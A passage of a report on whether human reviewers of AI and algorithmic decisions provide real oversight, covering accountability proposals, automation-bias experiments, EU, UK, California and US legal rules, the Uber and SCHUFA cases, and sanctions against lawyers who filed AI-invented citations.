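Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show by experiment that people can oversee it. Without that evidence, the agency could not rely on human review to make the system acceptable. Researchers could start with lay people in a laboratory, then test the staff who would do the reviewing. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's case, and the agency would keep monitoring its reviewers afterwards.

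Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts much of this but borrows a different idea from democratic theory. Democracies don't assume that officials are wise or honest. They hold elections, divide powers and use juries of twelve because any one person may be incompetent or corrupt. Laux proposes treating the people who oversee AI with the same institutional distrust, through six principles:

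- requiring them and their institutions to justify their role,
- limiting how long auditors serve,
- making some decisions collectively,
- limiting the power of any one oversight body,
- letting affected people appeal or sue, and
- making the oversight itself transparent.

These principles can conflict. For instance, replacing auditors regularly makes it harder for a company to win them over, but new auditors know less about the system. Laux also doubts that experiments can settle every question Green wants to test. Researchers can count deaths and injuries, but they can't measure how well reviewers protect people's rights until someone decides what a fair result is.

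A good reply to Green's distrust of individual review is that institutions are slow and deal in averages. An agency could prove that its reviewers catch most errors and still harm the patient whose case they get wrong. Frances Walter needed someone to act on day 17, not a better procurement process. If one doctor is responsible for the decision, the patient knows whom to question, and the doctor has a reason to say "I won't sign this". Laux's proposals for appeals and for liability when overseers are negligent would help protect that patient, and Laux regards keeping humans in control as the essence of oversight.

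NaviHealth's employees show both the value and the weakness of this reply. They could see that patients were sick when the algorithm gave only a target date, and some of them objected. Their objections achieved little because their superiors could overrule them. A doctor's right to refuse protects a patient only if refusing has an effect. The insurer would therefore have to guarantee that she can decline to sign without risking her job, and that payment continues until someone else has examined the case. These guarantees would also make it fairer to hold her answerable for what she does sign.

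Green would still hold reviewers accountable for what an employer could reasonably expect of them, but would place more of the accountability on the leaders who chose the system. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether individuals should ever answer for a decision than about whether an organization may use their sign-off before it has shown that review works. Requiring proof first seems right for new systems that could do serious harm. But if a system is already in use, removing the reviewers while the institution gathers evidence could leave patients with no human checking the system's decisions.

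### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible tests of successful oversight. Either the human and AI together must do better than the AI alone, or they must do no worse than the human alone. In the heart-sound trial, the doctors failed the first test when the AI was reliable and the second when it wasn't. An organization should therefore measure the human alone, the AI alone, and the two together, using cases with known answers and an AI whose accuracy varies.

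That would show whether review works, but not whether personal accountability helps. To test both, the insurer could randomly divide its doctors into four groups. Two groups would have to defend a sample of their decisions, and two would not. Within each pair, one group would keep the usual queue and information, while the other would get more time, fuller records and a protected right to refuse.

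If ability is the main obstacle, accountability should help only the better-equipped doctors. If the better-equipped doctors' decisions are still no better than the AI's, Green's scepticism is justified for this task. If accountable doctors correct more errors even with the usual queue, the case for individual responsibility is stronger. With 40 doctors and four planted errors each per month, the insurer would need about five months to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the effects of accountability in the two conditions. It would need longer if the doctors differ in skill.

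Green's claim that oversight rules legitimize bad systems needs a different kind of evidence. The Zurich experiment provides a little, since people chose the algorithm more often when they could adjust its answers, even though their adjustments didn't help. A better test would compare agencies that must prove their reviewers are effective with similar agencies that need only appoint them. If Green is right, the first group should reject more faulty systems before they reach the public.

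The value of refusing to sign is the hardest to measure, since a refusal may help a patient without improving average accuracy. The insurer could send every refused case to independent doctors who aren't told what the AI recommended or which reviewer refused to sign. It should mix in cases that other reviewers signed, to learn whether refusals identify wrongful denials or just difficult patients. It should also record how long each patient went without care.

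## What the law asks of human reviewers

Laws on automated decisions rarely hold the reviewer personally accountable. If a bank's reviewer approves the refusal of the electrician's loan without reading it, the bank answers to a regulator or a court, while the reviewer answers only to the bank. Lawyers are an important exception, because a lawyer who signs a court filing answers personally to the judge.

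The European Union's AI Act also divides the duty between the provider, which develops the AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. In this case, the deployer is the bank.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Who answers to whom | For what | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider to national authorities | Building a system that people can effectively oversee | Tests or design files showing that reviewers can't interpret or stop it |
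| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Same dates | Deployer to national authorities | Appointing competent reviewers with authority and support | Missing training, impossible workloads, powerless reviewers |
| GDPR, Article 22 | In force | Organization to data protection authorities and courts | Not leaving significant decisions to software alone, with some exceptions | No reviewer, or one whose part is only symbolic |
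| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | In force since February 2026 | Organization to the regulator and courts | Providing safeguards when no human is meaningfully involved | Missing safeguards, and reviewers with no real say |
| California's privacy regulations | Main duties start in January 2027 | Business to the state privacy agency and attorney general | Notice, explanation and a way out when software replaces human decisions | Missing notices, and reviewers who lack knowledge or authority |
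| US federal courts, Rule 11 | In force | Lawyer to the judge | Making a reasonable inquiry before signing | A cited case that doesn't exist |

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include most of those that assess people's credit or select job applicants. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by interpreting its output, disregarding that output and stopping the system. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

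The Act requires a second reviewer for one use, which is identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although some police and border uses can be exempt.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. If a type of system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, its provider can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

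The Act already requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI. But as Cuatrecasas notes, the revised article makes clear that nobody has to reach a specific level of understanding.

Even once Article 14 applies, it may be hard to enforce. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the Act explicitly requires only the provider to make reviewers aware of automation bias. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bank, as the deployer, controls the reviewer's training, workload and accountability. They think Article 26 could plausibly be read to give deployers a similar duty, but that article doesn't mention automation bias.

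They also see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. Such a notice may do little. In the Austrian experiment on personnel selection, telling people that they were legally responsible did not significantly increase their checking.

Suppose a loan reviewer approves the software's wrongful refusal of an electrician's application, and the electrician complains. To prove a breach, a regulator might have to show that the reviewer wasn't aware of her tendency to over-rely on the software. That is hard to prove because awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision seldom shows that bias caused it. If a careful reviewer misses 40 percent of errors and a careless one misses 80 percent, the careless reviewer is only twice as likely to miss any given error. She is 32 times as likely to miss five in a row, but someone would have to discover all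 five.

Repeating the review as an experiment would give better evidence, but it would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect regulators and courts to rely on experts, who could look at what the reviewers learned about automation bias and how long they spent on each decision. An average like Cigna's 1.2 seconds would strongly suggest that reviewers did not scrutinize the decisions. The experiment with circuit boards showed that a normal review time is much weaker evidence that they did.

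Article 14 calls for effective oversight, which Laux and Ruschemeier argue would mean little if nobody had to check whether a provider's explanation of the problem worked. They therefore reject the argument, which providers might make, that the Act only requires providers to enable awareness and that explaining the problem is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier seem right, but no court has yet decided the point.

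A system can also be exempt from the oversight duties. Under Article 6, the provider can decide for itself that a system in a sensitive area is not high-risk because, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence an earlier human assessment without proper human review. The Act sets no standard for what the reviewer must do. A provider could therefore cite human review to avoid the oversight duties.

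### What counts as a human decision under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If courts accepted any human involvement as enough, a company could avoid Article 22 by paying someone to approve decisions without reviewing them.

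In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its software only raised the suspicion and that employees in its risk team made the decision. A lower court had agreed, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the employees' part was much more than symbolic.

The ruling required Uber, which had the records, to show that the review was real. The drivers could not see what happened inside Uber's risk team, so they could never have proved that its staff were careless. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines on Article 22 that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. These criteria give an idea of what a company should be able to show.

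In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over automated decisions about drivers. The fine followed a 2020 complaint by a French human rights group on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in some deactivations for suspected fraud or low ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* reports that only one GDPR fine has been larger and that Uber will appeal.

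The fine shows that breaking Article 22 can be expensive. But the company was fined for having no human reviewer, which is much easier to prove than having a bad one. A company that reads only the headline might conclude that it just needs to hire someone to sign off on the AI's decisions, even without scrutinizing them.

The EU Court of Justice made that response riskier in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA said it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this can be true even if the person at the bank has real power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a company could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be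 making automated decisions under the GDPR.

Under the SCHUFA test, a court considers what happens in practice, such as whether a poor score nearly always leads to a refusal, rather than the reviewer's job title. This is better than checking whether somebody signed. But a high agreement rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show whether reviewers are checking the scores. To determine that, a court would also need evidence about which scores were wrong and what the reviewers did about them.

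### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it on 5 February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system of safeguards. An organization can now let software make most significant decisions alone, but it must tell people about the decision, let them comment on and contest it, and give them access to human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health information.

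Under the UK's new law, a decision counts as automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", a phrase the law doesn't fully define. According to *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules*, anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can also make regulations on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

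The change may have made companies less tempted to appoint sham reviewers. Under the old rule, a token signature could make an unlawful decision look lawful. Now a company that admits its decisions are automated can usually go ahead, so a token signature saves it only the cost of the safeguards. That saving may still tempt companies that make many such decisions.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, studied automated tools in recruitment. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* reports that many employers told the ICO their tools only supported human decisions, but that the evidence often showed no meaningful human involvement. These employers may have believed what they said, because a recruiter who reads only the applications that the software ranked highly does make real decisions about those applicants,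 even though the software alone has rejected the rest.

The ICO's toolkit for auditors, *Human review*, calls for reviewers with appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. The ICO consulted on a draft of more detailed guidance on the new law from 31 March to 29 May 2026, but its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising from 13 November, still lists that guidance as forthcoming. The ICO must also prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Burges Salmon's *Automated decision-making* (2026). Employers therefore have to follow the new rules without final guidance from the regulator on what a reviewer must do.

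Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wants stronger rules. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), a summary of its 14 September report, the committee says that having a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. According to Crick's *Human rights in the loop* (2026), the committee expects a reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

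This kind of independence is hard to achieve. The Greek teachers had the evidence and the final say, but seeing a proposed mark still shifted their grades towards it. DWP's benefits officers come closer because they never see the model's rating. If Parliament took the committee's wording literally, many organizations would have to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer had reached her own.

The committee also objects that developers are too free to pass liability on to the organizations that use their systems. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), argues that whoever can best prevent a harm should be responsible for it. These are recommendations, not law. The government had two months to respond, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed with no commitments.

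### California's definition of a reviewer

California's privacy agency has written the most specific of these definitions. Its regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those decisions. The rules cover areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, although some data that other privacy laws protect is exempt.

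The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid that label, a business needs a human reviewer who

- knows how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision,
- reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

This is close to the report's definition of scrutiny, because the reviewer has to look at evidence beyond the AI's answer. It also gives regulators concrete questions to ask. An employer's reviewer fails the first requirement if they can't say what a candidate's score measures, and the second if they never open the application.

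If the reviewer meets all three requirements, the business doesn't have to provide the notice, explanation and opt-out that the rules otherwise require. (In some cases it can replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human who has the power to overturn the decision.) The business therefore has a financial reason to say that its reviewers qualify.

But scrutiny also requires the reviewer's answer to depend on whether the software is right, and the definition omits this. A recruiter who studied every application but always sided with the software would still meet the definition.

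### Lawyers and AI-invented citations

Court filings come much closer to strong personal accountability than any of these systems do. Under Rule 11 of the US federal rules of civil procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of her knowledge after a reasonable inquiry. The judge can punish her if she didn't make that inquiry. Her name is on the document, she knows who will read it, and the opposing lawyer has an incentive to look for mistakes.

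The lawyer can also catch the error easily. AI systems sometimes invent court cases, complete with names and dates, but she can look up a citation in a legal database in a minute or two. She has the skill and information to identify a fake case and the authority to remove it. If accountability can make any reviewer check an AI's output, it should do so here.

In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had done the research, and the other had signed the filing without checking the research. The case made news around the world, but lawyers kept making the same mistake.

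Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. By November 2025 it held more than 500 cases from around the world and was growing by two or three a day. If that pace has continued, the total is now well over 1,000. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves, so the total overstates how often lawyers are at fault.

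Judges often respond with a warning or a fine of a few thousand dollars, but some have gone further. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from earlier cases were fabricated. England's High Court warned in June 2025 that lawyers who cite false cases could face proceedings for contempt of court.

Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, imposed harsher sanctions in July 2025. A lawyer defending a former prison official had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and colleagues whose names were also on the filings had not caught the mistake. Manasco publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred the matter to the state bar. She reasoned that if fines and public embarrassment were effective deterrents, there would not be so many cases to cite.

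That inference is tempting, but the number of cases can't support it. The number depends on how many filings lawyers prepare with AI, how often they leave in an invented citation and how often somebody notices. Some invented figures show how a deterrent could work while the count rises:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings prepared with AI | 100,000 | 500,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 1% | 0.4% |
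| Filings with an invented citation | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that a court notices | 20% | 40% |
| Cases in the database | 200 | 800 |

In this example, the database grows four times as fast in the second year, even though each filing is 60 percent less likely to contain an invented citation. The real figures could equally obscure a failure, because the share of bad filings could fall if AI systems invent fewer citations each year, even if lawyers check no more than before.

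The database records filings in which checking failed. Nobody knows how many lawyers found an invented case and removed it before filing, perhaps because they had read about the fines. Without that number, we cannot calculate what share of the AI's errors lawyers catch or whether that share has risen.

Courts could find out more by checking every citation in a random sample of filings each year. To separate the effect of sanctions from the effect of better software, they could tell a randomly chosen group of lawyers beforehand that their citations would be checked, then compare that group with the others. The checking is simple enough for software to do most of it.

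The cases show that a signature and a known judge don't guarantee even an easy check, perhaps partly because typical fines are small compared with the cost of checking. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 2 percent chance that her brief contains an invented case and a 50 percent chance that someone will notice it. With a $5,000 fine, checking saves her an expected $50, which might pay for ten minutes of her time. If she also expects to lose $50,000 in future work, the saving is $550. A lawyer who thinks the software never invents cases sees no saving, however large the fine, which may be why some lawyers are surprised when the judge writes to them.

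### A reviewer who exists and a reviewer who catches errors

None of these rules requires an organization to measure what share of the AI's errors its reviewers catch. They mostly require what reviewers need to catch errors, such as competence, authority and access to the evidence. These requirements are worthwhile, and a regulator can check them from job descriptions, training records and interviews before anyone is harmed.

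The Amsterdam ruling and the SCHUFA judgment go further, because a company may have to show what its reviewers did or how much the final decision depended on the score. But a bank could document an hour of careful reading for every refused loan without learning whether the reviewers caught any errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the AI Act requires a provider's technical documents to include the system's expected accuracy, both overall and for particular groups. The Act requires no matching figure for the human reviewer, although the case for using a high-risk system often depends on the reviewer catching its mistakes. They suggest that the best standard would be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they expect EU lawmakers to be reluctant to impose such a costly rule on every high-risk system. They propose instead that the Act's technical standards refer to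 the latest research on how people work with AI.

The current rules may even discourage testing. If a bank plants errors to test its reviewers and finds that they catch 30 percent, a regulator or customer could use that result against it. A bank that never tests looks better because its only record is its training certificates. Lawmakers could remove this disadvantage by requiring the test and penalizing organizations that don't run it or that ignore the result. Green would similarly require agencies to prove that people can oversee an algorithm before the agencies use it.

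Requiring reviewers to catch a set share of errors would be harder to justify. Some decisions have no agreed right answer, small organizations would see too few errors to measure the catch rate well, and any fixed target would tempt organizations to plant errors that are easy to catch. But a large lender or insurer could at least report how many known errors it planted, how many its reviewers caught, and how many correct answers they overturned. As of December 2026, none of the rules described here requires it to know any of these numbers.
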